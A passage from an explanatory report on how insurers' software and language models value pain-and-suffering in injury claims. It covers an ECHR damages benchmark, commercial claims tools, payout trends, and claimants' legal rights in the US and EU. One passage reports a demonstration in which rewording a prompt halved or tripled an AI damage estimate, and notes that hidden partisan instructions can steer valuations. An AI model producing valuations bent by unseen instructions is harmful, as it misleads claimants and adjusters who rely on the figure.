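The MiniMax agent seems to have improved mostly by reading that the court had awarded nothing in some cases, so its improvement is not good evidence that the agents could price suffering well if they had a complete file. Before the change, mistakes on zero-award cases contributed about €7,230 to the agent's average error, and the change reduced that average by €7,752. If the agent then got every zero right, those cases account for about 93% of the gain, and its error on cases with an actual award fell by only about 6%. Knowing how much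 the applicants wanted, and why the court gave them something, seems to have helped surprisingly little with predicting the amount.

The run added the claims and the reasoning together, so their separate effects can't be measured from it. This matters for insurance because an adjuster deciding on an offer has the claimant's demand but no judge's reasoning yet. A run with the claims alone would take little work and would be the closest match to an insurer's position. Until then, the errors without the extra information are probably the better guide. The run also shows why the researchers were so careful about withholding text. A program tested on complete judgments may seem to predict awards very well when it has only found the amount later in the text.

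The language models in the test, including GPT-5.4, are older than the strongest models of late 2026, and most of the results come from a single run. Newer models may well stop multiplying by the number of applicants, and they may get better at judging how large an award should be. No model can work out from the facts alone that an applicant filed late, so some of the zero-award problem would remain. A retest would also need fresh judgments, because the court publishes its decisions and a newer model may have been trained on the test cases.

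Any program's score is also limited, because judges can reasonably award different sums on the same facts, as mock jurors did in the asbestos trial, and the benchmark counts every difference from the actual award as an error. Pu and colleagues say their test measures agreement with the court's past practice, not whether an award is right, and they ask people not to use it to anchor settlements.

### From Strasbourg to a sore neck

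Human rights awards are probably harder to predict than ordinary injury awards. In Chang and colleagues' Taiwanese study, a statistical model explained 58% of the variation in awards for pain, while the best program in the Strasbourg test explained about 20%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Taiwanese model used a logarithmic scale, which shrinks the influence of huge awards, and the researchers tested it on the same cases they fitted it to. But an injury claim comes with medical bills, which were among the best predictors in Taiwan, and a person held in an illegal prison has nothing equivalent.

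Pu and colleagues cite three earlier attempts to predict awards of this sort. Dal Pont and colleagues (2023) studied compensation for non-material harm to airline customers in Brazil. Hsieh, Chen and Sun (2021) studied mental suffering damages after fatal car accidents in Taiwan, and Conrad and Al-Kofahi (2017) used American jury verdicts to value cases. The Brazilian and Taiwanese studies each cover one type of case, which avoids comparing harms as different as a delayed flight and a death, but the resulting programs can't be used for other claims.

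CatBoost was noticeably better at ranking cases than at pricing them. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.53 with the real one, where 1 would be perfect, but it explained only about 9% of the variation in euros. Colossus also separates the two tasks, using severity points to rank cases and a curve to price them. A trained model could perhaps do the ranking while a court or legislature openly set the prices.

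*Assessment of damages ex machina?*, a 2026 paper on tort law, describes a similar division of labour. It argues that machine learning can speed up the assessment of routine losses such as vehicle damage, while for non-pecuniary losses it can show patterns in past decisions and support more consistent awards. The second use is close to what the French ministry wanted from DataJust, and likewise depends above all on good data and respect for full reparation.

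### Language models as simulated jurors

A negotiator needs to know how far apart two juries could be, and a single predicted figure doesn't show that. The French virtual judges were an attempt to estimate this spread from past decisions. Another way is to give a language model the evidence, ask it hundreds of times to answer as a juror, and treat the answers as a sample of possible jurors. The Strasbourg test isn't direct evidence about this method, because the researchers asked for the court's figure and used settings that produce nearly the same answer each time.

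The asbestos trial that Diamond and colleagues showed to 1,042 people would make a good test for simulated jurors. They would have to reach similar verdicts and a similar median award for pain, and disagree as much as the real jurors did. Matching the disagreement looks the hardest. Age, race, income and political opinions are the obvious traits to vary among simulated jurors, but almost none of them was related to the size of the award among the real ones. A model that produced the right spread from these traits would be doing so for the wrong reason, perhaps by exaggerating stereotypes.

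The results of that trial were also published in 1998, so a model might reproduce them from its training data. A fair test needs a new trial in which human mock jurors watch the same evidence and the researchers keep the jurors' awards private until the simulation is finished. In one version, the plaintiff's lawyer should ask for ten times as much. If the simulated awards rise much more or much less than the real ones, insurers and claimants could not rely on the simulation to decide what to offer or ask for.

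## Language models on both sides of the settlement

Almost every language model in the Strasbourg test did worse than a program that gave everyone the same amount. Companies that sell AI for injury claims mostly avoid that problem by using language models for paperwork and getting the price elsewhere, usually from records of past settlements.

Colossus works only from what an adjuster enters on its form. A language model can take in the whole file, including doctors' notes, police reports and transcripts of testimony. A claimant's lawyer can also use one to draft a demand, the letter and supporting documents requesting a sum from the insurer. Daniel Ivtsan, who manages AI products at a company serving lawyers, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers, Plaintiff Bar Wage AI Arms Race* that over 70% of insurers reportedly still use Colossus, but he gives no source.

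A language model that reads the whole file could fix one problem critics complain about, that adjusters enter a milder injury than the doctors diagnosed. The model should find every diagnosis, and some products link each one to the page it came from. But the file also includes the demand, which Colossus ignored, and the sum demanded could pull the model's valuation toward it, as it does with people.

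### What insurers buy

Verisk is the parent of Insurance Services Office, which sold one of Colossus's early rivals. Verisk's 2026 brochure *Liability Navigator* describes a program that helps adjusters assess general damages using models built from the insurer's own past payments. A newer feature summarizes the demand, which Verisk advertises takes less than 15 minutes instead of four to five hours.

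The adjuster then gets a screen with the damages, a recommended range and suggested next steps. According to Verisk's *Advancing Bodily Injury Claims Through Continuous Innovation*, this screen preserves "the underlying assessment model". So the language model speeds up the reading, but the amount for pain still depends on what the insurer has paid before. If this creates a feedback loop like the one in Colossus's tuning, the loop could run faster, because Verisk refreshes its models every six to twelve months, while Allstate retuned Colossus every twelve to eighteen.

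CLARA Analytics (2025) sells insurers a program called Claims DocIntel Pro, which writes four summaries of the medical file: the first injury, the treatment since, further care to consider, and earlier injuries or illnesses. It also flags demands with a deadline. Refusing one can leave the insurer liable for more than the policy limit.

CLARA has since connected these summaries to the models that score a claim's risk. Mixides (2026), in *CLARA Analytics launches new integration between its Triage platform and CLARA DocIntel*, reported that the scores now draw on earlier injuries, treatment patterns and the approach the claimant's lawyer takes in the demand. Two people with the same injury could therefore get different scores if their lawyers write differently. Adjusters use the score to decide which claims to look at first, and it doesn't set an offer. CLARA says its customers spend 83% less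 time reviewing medical records.

Other companies focus on checking the claimant's story. Wisedocs compares a demand with the bills, medical records and testimony to find gaps. *The Real Impact of AI in P&C Claims* (Sorrells, 2026), by DigitalOwl's sales director, lists duplicate bills and overlong treatment among the things insurers can catch earlier with AI. DigitalOwl also sells to lawyers, promoting demand letters that highlight worsening conditions and include pain scores.

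The makers stress that a person still decides what to pay. Their figures mostly measure time saved. None of these companies' documents gives the system's average error in valuing claims it had not seen, the figure Pu and colleagues designed their test to produce.

### What claimants' lawyers buy

EvenUp is the best-known company on the claimants' side. EvenUp (2026) says that 30% of the top 100 injury firms use its software and that it handles more than 10,000 cases a week. In May it launched a service that combines AI with its own case managers, who collect the records, prepare the demand and negotiate with the insurer. Its assistant, Companion, searches a firm's cases for problems such as missing MRI scans and undiagnosed brain injuries.

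EvenUp says that this service helps firms recover 95% of the available third-party policy limits. That figure depends heavily on which cases firms send. If a driver carries only Illinois's minimum coverage of $25,000 and the bills come to $32,000, the insurer may well pay the limit no matter who writes the demand.

EvenUp's valuation tool, Settlement Repository, works much like a traditional search for comparable cases. The lawyer enters the injury or a description of the case and can filter by treatment, policy limit, place and even the adjuster's name. The system finds similar past settlements and bases an estimate on them. According to EvenUp's *Settlement Repository*, it also flags the highest-value similar settlement.

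That last feature helps in negotiation but is a misleading guide to what a claim is worth. Suppose a firm has twenty similar settlements that average $20,000, with a standard deviation of $9,000. If they follow a bell curve, the highest will typically be about $37,000. A lawyer who opens with that figure is citing a real case, but one that settled for almost twice the average.

### Mighty and the claimant without a lawyer

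Mighty offers free software to people who have no lawyer. LawNext's *Can AI Agents Settle PI Cases?* (2026) covered its launch in January. Users answered questions and uploaded their records, and the software used case details, experts' rules and language models to produce a "Live Estimate" of the claim's worth. With the user's permission, it then negotiated with the insurer. Mighty said it had already settled several cases without human involvement, and testimonials on its website gave amounts from $5,500 to $8,500.

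By November 2026 Mighty had changed how it described itself. In *A well-handled claim is better for everyone*, a page for insurers, it answers "No" to the question of whether it determines a claim's value. In *Accident?*, the version for injured people, it writes, "We can't tell you if an offer is fair". The software now builds the case file, asks the insurer for its best offer and shows the user what the insurer counted. Mighty doesn't explain the change. One possible reason is that valuing a claim looks more like practising law, which only lawyers may do.

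Mighty now relies on lawyers in its network to judge the offer. They can review the file, and they are paid only from what they add to the offer. In Mighty's example, the offer is $18,750. A lawyer who charges a third of the total would have to win $28,125 for the client to break even. If that lawyer won $24,000, the client would keep only $16,000. A network lawyer who won the same amount would take a third of the increase, $1,750, and leave the client with $22,250.

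This is a much better deal for the client but a poor test of fairness. Mighty tells insurers that if no lawyer takes the case, the claimant learns something useful about the offer. The claimant learns that the gap is too small to pay for a lawyer's time, but a gap of $5,250 may be that small and still be more than a quarter of the offer. An insurer that understood this could offer just enough to keep lawyers away.

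Mighty charges the injured person nothing. Lawyers may pay it a fee when a user hires them, and others, such as people who negotiate lower medical bills, may pay it too. It earns nothing when someone simply accepts the insurer's offer.

### Whose past settlements?

More than 95% of cases settle privately, according to an EvenUp customer story, so whoever has the settlement records has the best guide to what insurers pay. Insurers had an enormous advantage, which Ivtsan thinks is shrinking as both sides build databases. The sizes in this table come from the products' makers, except CLARA's, which comes from Ivtsan. The information on the two products not yet described comes from LexisNexis' *Product Spotlight* (2026) and Stanford Law School's *Predict.Law* (2026), a summary of a presentation by the company's founders.

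| Product | Buyer | What it compares a claim with | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability Navigator | Insurers | The insurer's own past payments | Varies by insurer |
| CLARA | Insurers | Claims pooled from many insurers | Millions of closed claims |
| Settlement Repository | Claimants' lawyers | The firm's own past settlements | At least 2,000 from the past five years |
| Lexis Verdict & Settlement Analyzer | Lawyers | Verdicts and settlements | Over 1.6 million records |
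| Predict.Law | Injury lawyers | Past cases | Over 20,000 cases |

It is less clear how much settlement data claimants' lawyers share with each other. Ivtsan writes that EvenUp has gathered settlements from over 2,000 law firms, but EvenUp's product page, *Settlement Repository*, describes a search of "your firm's settlement database". EvenUp's *From Intake to Resolution* also advertises a larger collection of more than 250,000 verdicts and settlements. A firm needs about 400 settlements a year to qualify for Settlement Repository, so the client of a two-lawyer practice won't benefit from it.

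An insurer and a law firm record the same amount for a settlement they share, but their records cover different sets of settlements. A law firm's records cover only people who hired that firm, and firms often turn down small cases. The insurer's records also include people who negotiated without a lawyer and may have accepted less. Two programs could therefore give different averages for the same neck injury, even if each summarizes its records accurately.

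### Did AI raise payouts?

Insurers have been paying more for injuries while these tools have spread. CCC, which supplies software and data to auto insurers, compared US payouts for injuries and damaged vehicles. *Auto Claims Payout Trends in the Age of Generative AI* (Bahnsen, 2026) reports that injuries accounted for 52.3% of the combined total in 2025, up from 44.4% in 2022. 2025 was the first year in which injuries cost insurers more than vehicles.

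Bahnsen calls AI a "force multiplier" among several causes and says the timing doesn't prove that it caused the rise. By his figures, over the last two years of the period, injury claims became 4% more frequent, the average injury payout rose 21%, and vehicle-damage claims became 14% less frequent. As a rough check, the table reverses one of these changes at a time and leaves everything else as it was in 2025.

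| Change reversed | Injury share of 2025 payouts | Points of the 7.9-point rise removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 0 |
| 14% fall in vehicle-damage claims | 48.5% | 3.8 |
| 21% rise in the average injury payout | 47.5% | 4.8 |
| 4% rise in injury claims | 51.3% | 1.0 |
| AI adding 10% to 28% of injury payouts | 51.6% | 0.7 |
| AI adding 30% to 28% of injury payouts | 50.3% | 2.0 |

The rows don't add up to the total because the changes overlap and the average vehicle payout also changed. Nearly half of the shift seems to come from people making fewer vehicle claims, which has nothing to do with AI on injury claims. The row for fewer vehicle claims probably overstates their effect, because the missing claims were likely for small dents.

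The last two rows are guesses about AI's effect. The 28% is the share of law firms that told Thomson Reuters in 2025 that they used generative AI, which rose to 41% in 2026. The 30% is how much EvenUp claims its technology raises settlements. Burge and Smith, whose companies sell to insurers, wrote in Carrier Management that the real gain was half that, according to their information, and they used 10% for their calculations. In EvenUp's *Fielding Law Group Cuts Case Handoff Time by 90%*, one customer reports a gain similar to theirs, $2,000 to $3,000 more per case, which is 7% to 10% of CCC's average payout of about $30,000.

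So even if EvenUp's figure applied to every firm that used any generative AI, AI would explain only about a quarter of the shift. If AI also let firms take on more cases and caused the whole 4% rise in injury claims, it would explain nearly 40%. Injury firms may have adopted AI faster than other firms, which would make these estimates too low. But many of the firms in the survey probably used AI only for research or emails.

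The average medical bills that third-party claimants submitted rose from $24,300 in early 2023 to $32,300 in early 2026, or about 10% a year. At that rate, bills rise 21% in two years, the same as the rise in the average payout. The comparison is rough because the two averages seem to cover different groups of claims, but it doesn't suggest that payments for pain grew faster than the bills.

The number of procedures and the length of treatment barely changed, so the bills must have grown because of higher prices and different kinds of treatment. Bahnsen points to platelet-rich plasma injections, made from the patient's own blood, which average $11,000 to $12,000 per person. Claimants now have experimental procedures 122 days after the accident on average, compared with 166 days three years earlier. AI could have contributed too, since software that looks for missing scans gives a law firm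 a reason to suggest more of them. It could also have helped people get a diagnosis their doctors had missed.

Payouts were rising before the AI tools existed, which is the strongest evidence against a large role for AI. In the Insurance Research Council's data, the average injury payment rose by about 7% a year between mid-2017 and mid-2022. CCC puts the recent increase at 9% to 10% a year. The two sources use different claims, but they suggest that only two or three percentage points of the annual increase are new, and AI accounts for only part of that, alongside medical inflation, litigation funding and changing juries.

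AI may still have a larger effect from now on. In *Bodily Injury Is Now A Big Share of Auto Claims Payouts* (Jergler, 2026), Bahnsen says that work that used to take a law firm's staff days now takes hours. Insurers could measure the effect directly, because they know which firm sent each demand. For claims with similar injuries and bills, they could compare how settlements changed at a firm that adopted a tool with how they changed over the same period at firms that adopted it later.

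Insurers also blame data tools for larger verdicts, but much of their account concerns people rather than language models. *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving Up Verdicts, Settlements* (Rabb, 2026) describes plaintiffs' lawyers who test arguments online on as many as 1,200 mock jurors, each paid less than $60. A test that size could cost up to $72,000, which makes sense for a brain injury but not for a minor neck injury.

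### Do two models meet in the middle?

Some people in the industry expect AI to bring the two sides together. Joe Ledbetter, a developer at the claims app Encircle, says in *What Do AI Damage Estimates Bring to the Claims Table?* (Jergler, 2026) that two sides using AI are closer than "two humans assembling files". He was talking about repairs to damaged property, where both sides are trying to describe the same physical damage.

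Agreeing on the facts would help settle injury claims too, but a deal also depends on what each side expects from a trial. Suppose a trial would cost the claimant a third of the award and the insurer $10,000 in legal fees. If both sides' software predicts an award of $30,000, the claimant should accept anything above $20,000 and the insurer should pay anything up to $40,000, so they can settle. If the claimant's software predicts $45,000 and the insurer's predicts $15,000, the claimant wants at least $30,000 and the insurer will pay at most $25,000, so they go to court.

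In the first case, bargaining, not the software, still determines where in the $20,000 range they settle, and the better AI model may bargain more effectively. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had AI agents haggle over consumer goods, and larger models got better deals as both buyers and sellers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated supply contracts and found that more capable models also avoided bad contracts more reliably. Anyone can buy access to a strong model, so an insurer's lasting advantage is more likely to be its data and its willingness to wait.

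Claimants' use of chatbots may also widen the gap between the two sides. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, lawyers say that clients who use AI arrive with unrealistic expectations and second-guess their lawyers' advice. Lawyers have an interest in saying so, and some of those clients may have been right to question a low settlement.

A neutral system might do better than two partisan ones. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) tested a language model that talks to both parties, works out what each wants and uses that to help them agree. Since the late 1990s, Cybersettle, an older and simpler system used in insurance, has let each side enter a figure the other can't see. It settles the claim if the figures are close enough. Ivtsan puts Cybersettle's total at roughly 200,000 claims worth $1.4 billion, or about $7,000 each. The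 system doesn't estimate what the injury is worth, so neither side can accuse it of bias, but a claimant who doesn't know the usual price can still enter too low a number.

Whoever writes the instructions for a partisan system can choose its answer, and better models won't fix that. Timothy Wieneke, who runs a property claims company, built an AI tool that estimated roof damage in about 30 seconds with, by his account, 90–95% accuracy. He then showed a conference how to manipulate such estimates. He told Jergler that he could halve or triple the figure for the same repairs by changing the prompt.

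Wieneke was estimating property damage, not pain, so his sixfold range is little evidence of how far a prompt could move an injury valuation. But unlike pain, a roof can be measured by a second person, and its repairs have list prices. When valuing pain, an insurer could tell its model to give weight to gaps in treatment, and a law firm could tell its own to emphasize lost sleep. Both instructions are reasonable, and the person reading the resulting figure would probably never see either.

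## What a claimant can find out and challenge

A driver in Illinois has a sore neck after another car rear-ended hers, and the other driver's insurer offers her $8,000. The insurer's software had recommended $8,000 to $10,000. After $5,000 of medical bills and lost wages, the offer leaves her $3,000 for pain. She receives the offer and a release to sign, but doesn't know about the range.

To challenge the figure properly, she would have to learn that the insurer used a program, check what the adjuster entered, see the range the program produced, and find out how the insurer set its prices. She would then need someone with the power to change the offer, either at the insurer or in court. American law helps her little with this, mostly because she has no contract with the insurer. A driver in the European Union with the same neck injury and offer would get more help from the law, because EU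 data protection law covers anyone whose personal data a company uses, whether or not they are a customer.

### Learning that the insurer used a program

For about five years, Allstate had to tell claimants about Colossus. The 2010 agreement in the Idaho Department of Insurance's order includes four versions of a letter, for policyholders and third-party claimants, with and without lawyers. All four contain essentially the same paragraph, which names Colossus, explains that it assesses severity from the injury, treatment and prognosis, and calls its recommendation "only one factor among many".

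The Illinois claimant would have learned little from the letter except that a program might value her injury. Allstate sent it early, along with forms for releasing medical records, so Allstate could say only that staff "may use" Colossus. The letter didn't have to include the range, the injury code or the share of blame that the adjuster entered, or mention that the dollar values came from Allstate's own past settlements. It gave a phone number for questions but no procedure for objecting.

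She couldn't have enforced even this, because the agreement gave rights only to Allstate and the regulators. If Allstate had stopped sending the letters, a regulator would have had to notice and give the company 30 days to comply. The duty applied only to Allstate and lapsed in 2015. The Consumer Federation of America advised people to ask any insurer directly whether it had used a computer, and to complain to the state if the insurer refused to answer.

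The closest thing to a successor is NAIC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2023), a model bulletin that state insurance commissioners can issue. Commissioners who adopt it expect insurers to have a written program for controlling their AI, including AI used in paying claims, and to notify "impacted consumers" that AI systems are in use. By May 2026, Illinois, 23 other states and Washington DC had adopted the bulletin, according to NAIC (2026). California, Colorado, New York and Texas had their own guidance, and the other 22 states had neither.

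Colossus probably counts as AI under the bulletin despite its age. The definition covers any machine-based system whose recommendations influence decisions, and a program running 10,000 handwritten rules fits that. It is less clear whether the claimant counts as a consumer, because the bulletin never defines the word and she didn't buy anything from this insurer. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) notes that the bulletin gives insurers little direction on what the notice should contain, and suggests adding model wording and a description of what happens after an adverse decision. Without that, an insurer might argue that a line on its website is enough.

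Many claimants would have reason to want the notice. Cole and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of 193 car insurers, in which 80% were using AI in claims, planning to use it, or exploring it. Some used it to work out settlement amounts, mostly with models bought from other companies. The survey may not have counted Colossus, because its definition of AI focused on systems that learn or adapt, or whose steps were not programmed in advance.

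In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to tell people what it uses their data for and whether it makes automated decisions about them. Companies usually put this information in a long privacy notice, so a claimant may not read it.

### The entries and the range

The Consumer Federation of America also advised claimants to demand the range, refuse anything below the high figure, and ask for a written explanation if the insurer wouldn't pay it. It compared the range to the results of a medical test, which a patient has a right to see, but the Illinois claimant has no general right to see the insurer's valuation. Many states require insurers to give a reasonable explanation of a compromise offer, but one sentence saying that the claimant had a soft-tissue injury with no permanent impairment might be enough.

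The insurer has a reason to refuse, because a claimant who knew that the program had recommended up to $10,000 would not settle for $8,000. If the law made insurers show everyone the range, the high figure would soon become the usual settlement. Some insurers would probably then lower their curves, so claimants might gain less than the consumer group expected.

Showing the claimant the entries doesn't have this drawback and could help her as much. Suppose the $10,000 includes a 10% deduction because the adjuster entered her as partly to blame, although she was waiting at a red light. Correcting that entry would raise the range to between $8,889 and $11,111, adding $889 to an offer at the bottom. She could argue for the correction without knowing anything about the curve. She could likewise challenge a prognosis of "resolved" if she is still seeing a physical therapist.

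Under the 2010 agreement, Allstate's internal auditors had to check whether staff had entered data into the system accurately. But the audit reports went to company executives, and a claimant whose file contained a mistake had no right to be told.

In the EU, the claimant can ask the insurer for a copy of her personal data, normally free and within a month, and can have inaccurate data corrected. The injury code, the prognosis and the share of blame are all her personal data, and the range probably is too, since it is the insurer's assessment of her injury. The insurer can object that disclosure would harm other people's rights, including its own trade secrets, and national laws can restrict access to protect the handling of civil claims. An insurer in the middle of a negotiation would surely try both arguments to withhold the range, but it would have a harder time justifying secrecy about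 the injury code.

### The prices behind the range

Even $10,000 may be too low if the insurer set its curve too low. The claimant can't tell from her own file, because every other claimant's file in the region would have the same problem. She would need the tuning records or someone else's analysis of them.

Regulators have done one such analysis, of Allstate, but a claimant can't see it. The signatories to the 2010 agreement promised to treat all the working papers, data and communications from the examination as confidential under Illinois law. The other states had to make sure the examiner sent its materials to Illinois, and Allstate was entitled to notice of any outsider's request for them so it could oppose the request. The Consumer Federation of America objected to these "all-encompassing restrictions". The signatories also agreed that nobody should offer the agreement as evidence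 of wrongdoing, except to enforce it.

A claimant who sues can force the insurer to hand over documents during discovery, the stage before trial when each side must produce relevant evidence. Insurers commonly object that claims software and its settings are trade secrets. A judge can then issue a protective order that lets the claimant's lawyers see the documents but not use them outside the case, so the next claimant's lawyer has to start again. Allstate's 20% memo is public only because the court in *Hensley* lifted confidentiality.

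The trade-secret argument has some merit. A competitor could copy a current curve, and lawyers who knew the severity rules could coach doctors on what to write. Neither worry applies much to the payment rate, which is a single number per region, or to a curve that the insurer replaced ten years ago. A judge could release the rate and the old curve and keep the severity rules sealed.

The state commissioners are now developing a way to examine these systems regularly. Under the model bulletin, a regulator can ask how an insurer developed and tested a predictive model, and insurers' own controls should address the model's "regular tuning". The bulletin also suggests checking a model against expert review. Regulators began testing an AI examination tool in March 2026 (NAIC, 2026), and some are using it in examinations of how insurers treat consumers. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive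 an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* lists twelve pilot states. Florida and Iowa, two of the four states that led the Allstate examination, are taking part, but the other two, Illinois and New York, are not. The commissioners planned to consider adopting an updated version of the tool in November (NAIC, 2026).

This could catch an insurer that sets its curve 20% low, provided the examiners ask for payment rates. The claimant won't be able to use the answers, because regulators will rely on their examination powers to keep them confidential, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. The model bulletin likewise tells insurers to prioritize transparency while protecting trade secrets. Vendors can also restrict disclosure. In a survey that Cole and colleagues summarize, around 16% of home insurers had contracts with outside suppliers that could limit what they disclosed to regulators reviewing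 their rates. The earlier survey of car insurers didn't include the question.

European courts have gone further in limiting secrecy. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

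That kind of explanation could be very useful in a whiplash claim. The insurer might have to tell the claimant how much a prognosis of "needs more treatment" instead of "resolved" would have raised the range. She still wouldn't know whether the software's ranges are too low overall, and she has a right to the explanation only if the offer counts as an automated decision.

An earlier ruling, *SCHUFA* (2023), helps with that condition. A German lender had turned down a loan applicant after the credit bureau SCHUFA gave her a poor score. The bureau argued that it had only produced a number and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender might not know how the score worked and the bureau would not have made the decision.

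An insurer would argue that Colossus is different because an adjuster chooses the codes and, at Allstate, a consultant sets the final range. That argument is fair, at least where staff often depart from the recommendation. It is weaker if a language model reads the file, fills in the form and suggests a figure that the adjuster nearly always accepts. The insurer could also say that an offer decides nothing because the claimant is free to refuse it. Both rulings were about credit, so neither settles the question for injury claims.

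### Asking a person to reconsider

Several American states have passed laws requiring a human to review AI decisions about insurance, and nearly all of these laws concern health insurance. The table draws on Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), RISE's *AI health insurance laws*, a Mondaq summary of three states' statutes, and Cole and colleagues' survey of state law. The last column is an inference from what each law covers.

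| Law or proposal | What it covers | Does it reach the $8,000 offer? |
|---|---|---|
| Laws in Arizona, California, Georgia, Iowa, Maryland, Nebraska, Texas and Utah | Health insurers' decisions about treatment | No |
| Illinois law taking effect in 2028 | Health insurers that lower the billing code on a doctor's claim | No |
| Colorado SB 21-169 | Any insurance practice that uses outside consumer data | Only if the model unfairly discriminates, for example by race |
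| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Important decisions in listed fields, including insurance | Doubtful for a third-party claimant |
| Florida HB 527 | Denied or reduced claims at most insurers | Perhaps, but it failed |
| Draft model act from state legislators | Claim denials and adjustments | Perhaps, if her state adopted it |

From 2028, Illinois will require a person to check the decision before a health insurer downgrades a doctor's bill, but insurers will still be able to use software to price a patient's pain without a person checking the result.

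A broader Florida bill would have stopped most insurers from denying a claim or reducing a payment solely because of an AI system or algorithm, according to the committee analysis *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (Florida House of Representatives, 2026). A qualified person would have had to analyze the claim independently, check the software's output, and keep a record of the reasons. The bill defined an algorithm broadly enough to include Colossus. It passed the House 108 to 0 on March 5, 2026, and died in a Senate committee eight days later (Florida Senate, 2026).

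Even if the bill had passed, it might not have covered the claimant. The insurer hasn't denied her claim, and $8,000 is hard to call a reduction when nobody had previously put a price on her pain. The explanations the bill required would have gone to policyholders, not to claimants like her. NCOIL's *Model Act Regarding Insurers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), drafted by a national council of state legislators, may protect her better because it would also stop insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a claim "adjustment", according to minutes published by NAIC (2025). The minutes also record strong opposition from the industry.

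Rules against relying "solely" on software have a more basic weakness in injury claims because an adjuster is already involved. The adjuster who typed in the codes and read out the figure can truthfully say that a person made the decision. A second review helps only if the reviewer values the injury before seeing the program's range, since the range would otherwise pull the reviewer's estimate toward it. The Florida bill came closest to requiring this, with its independent analysis.

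Colorado's new law is better on this point. Nixon Peabody's *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the human reviewer must have authority to override the decision and not simply default to the system's output. A company must also explain an adverse outcome in plain language within 30 days and correct factual errors in the person's data. But the right to correction excludes opinions, predictions and scores, and the company owes a human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so an insurer could easily argue that a dispute over $2,000 doesn't justify one.

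It's also uncertain whether the claimant would qualify under Colorado's new act if the crash had happened in Denver. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* lists insurance among the fields covered, but she is claiming against someone else's policy rather than seeking insurance herself. *Colorado legislature again amends landmark AI law*, from the privacy group EPIC, notes that many industries are exempt. Under the previous act, insurers counted as compliant if they followed the commissioner's separate rules on data and algorithms, which are mainly about discrimination.

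Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new law, and the rules for applying it were still in draft in October. That month, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained for the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses couldn't rely on the attorney general's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Claimants have reason to worry that the attorney general will keep that promise, because one low offer is unlikely to be an egregious or intentional violation.

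California may eventually act too. Its insurance department is surveying insurers about their use of AI and will hold a public workshop on December 15, 2026, with human oversight among the topics (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026).

Article 22 of the GDPR generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The contract exception doesn't cover third-party claimants, because they have no contract with the insurer. The lack of a contract therefore strengthens their position in Europe, although it weakens it in Illinois. Injury claims also involve health data, for which the article requires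 either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

An insurer can avoid all this by having an adjuster make a real decision, which is presumably what the article's drafters wanted. A claimant who suspects that the adjuster only passed on the program's figure could cite *SCHUFA*, but she would need evidence of how often adjusters depart from the program's figures. Allstate's 90% figure wouldn't be enough, because it refers to the consultant's range, not the program's.

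The EU's AI Act probably adds little for claimants. Its list of high-risk uses covers AI for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance, but not a motor insurer's valuation of a neck injury. The Act's high-risk duties therefore don't apply to that valuation, and neither does its right to an explanation, which depends on the same list. The list does include AI that helps apply the law to facts in some forms of alternative dispute resolution, so a neutral AI mediator could face stricter rules than the insurer's program.

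### Taking the offer to court

If the insurer won't raise its offer, the Illinois claimant can sue the other driver. The jury would value her neck injury without reviewing the insurer's work. American evidence rules generally keep settlement offers out of a trial over the amount, so jurors wouldn't hear about the $8,000 offer. The program's range also isn't evidence of how much her neck hurts. She could win $10,000 without anyone establishing whether the adjuster had entered the wrong code.

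She would probably lose money by trying. If her lawyer took a third, she would need an award of $12,000, well above the top of the range, to keep as much as the insurer is offering. Suing in small claims court, where she could represent herself, is the more realistic threat, but the insurer knows that few people go through with it.

A driver claiming on her own underinsured motorist policy is in a better position, because in many states she could sue her insurer for bad faith. The data entered into Colossus and the range it produced would then be relevant evidence of how the insurer had handled her claim. But Cole and colleagues found no enacted state law that expressly lets consumers sue an insurer for misusing AI. Bills in Pennsylvania and Rhode Island would allow such suits against health insurers.

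In every EU member state, the motor insurance directive lets the claimant sue the other driver's insurer directly. It also gives the insurer three months to respond. If the insurer doesn't contest liability and she has put a figure on her losses, it must make a reasoned offer, and otherwise it must send a reasoned reply. In many European countries the loser pays much of the winner's legal costs, which makes fighting over $2,000 more sensible if she has a strong case and riskier if she doesn't.

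A claimant can complain to the data protection authority for free if the insurer refuses to hand over her data. The authority can order the insurer to disclose the entries in the software, and perhaps the settlement range it produced, but it can't decide how much her injury is worth. If the order takes a year, she will have to choose between settling without the information and waiting for it without knowing whether the range will be useful.

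## Whether software should copy juries or apply a schedule

If the Illinois claimant with the sore neck could see the adjuster's entries, the range and the curve behind it, she could correct a wrong code. But to argue that the curve is too low, she would need a view about what it ought to match. Consistency is not enough to settle that. In *Putting a Price on Pain-and-Suffering Damages*, Avraham (2006) points out that a law that paid nobody for pain would treat all claimants alike.

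The curve could match jury awards, past settlements or a published schedule. Some scholars would prefer to base the amount instead on how much an injury takes away from a person's life.

### Juries as the model

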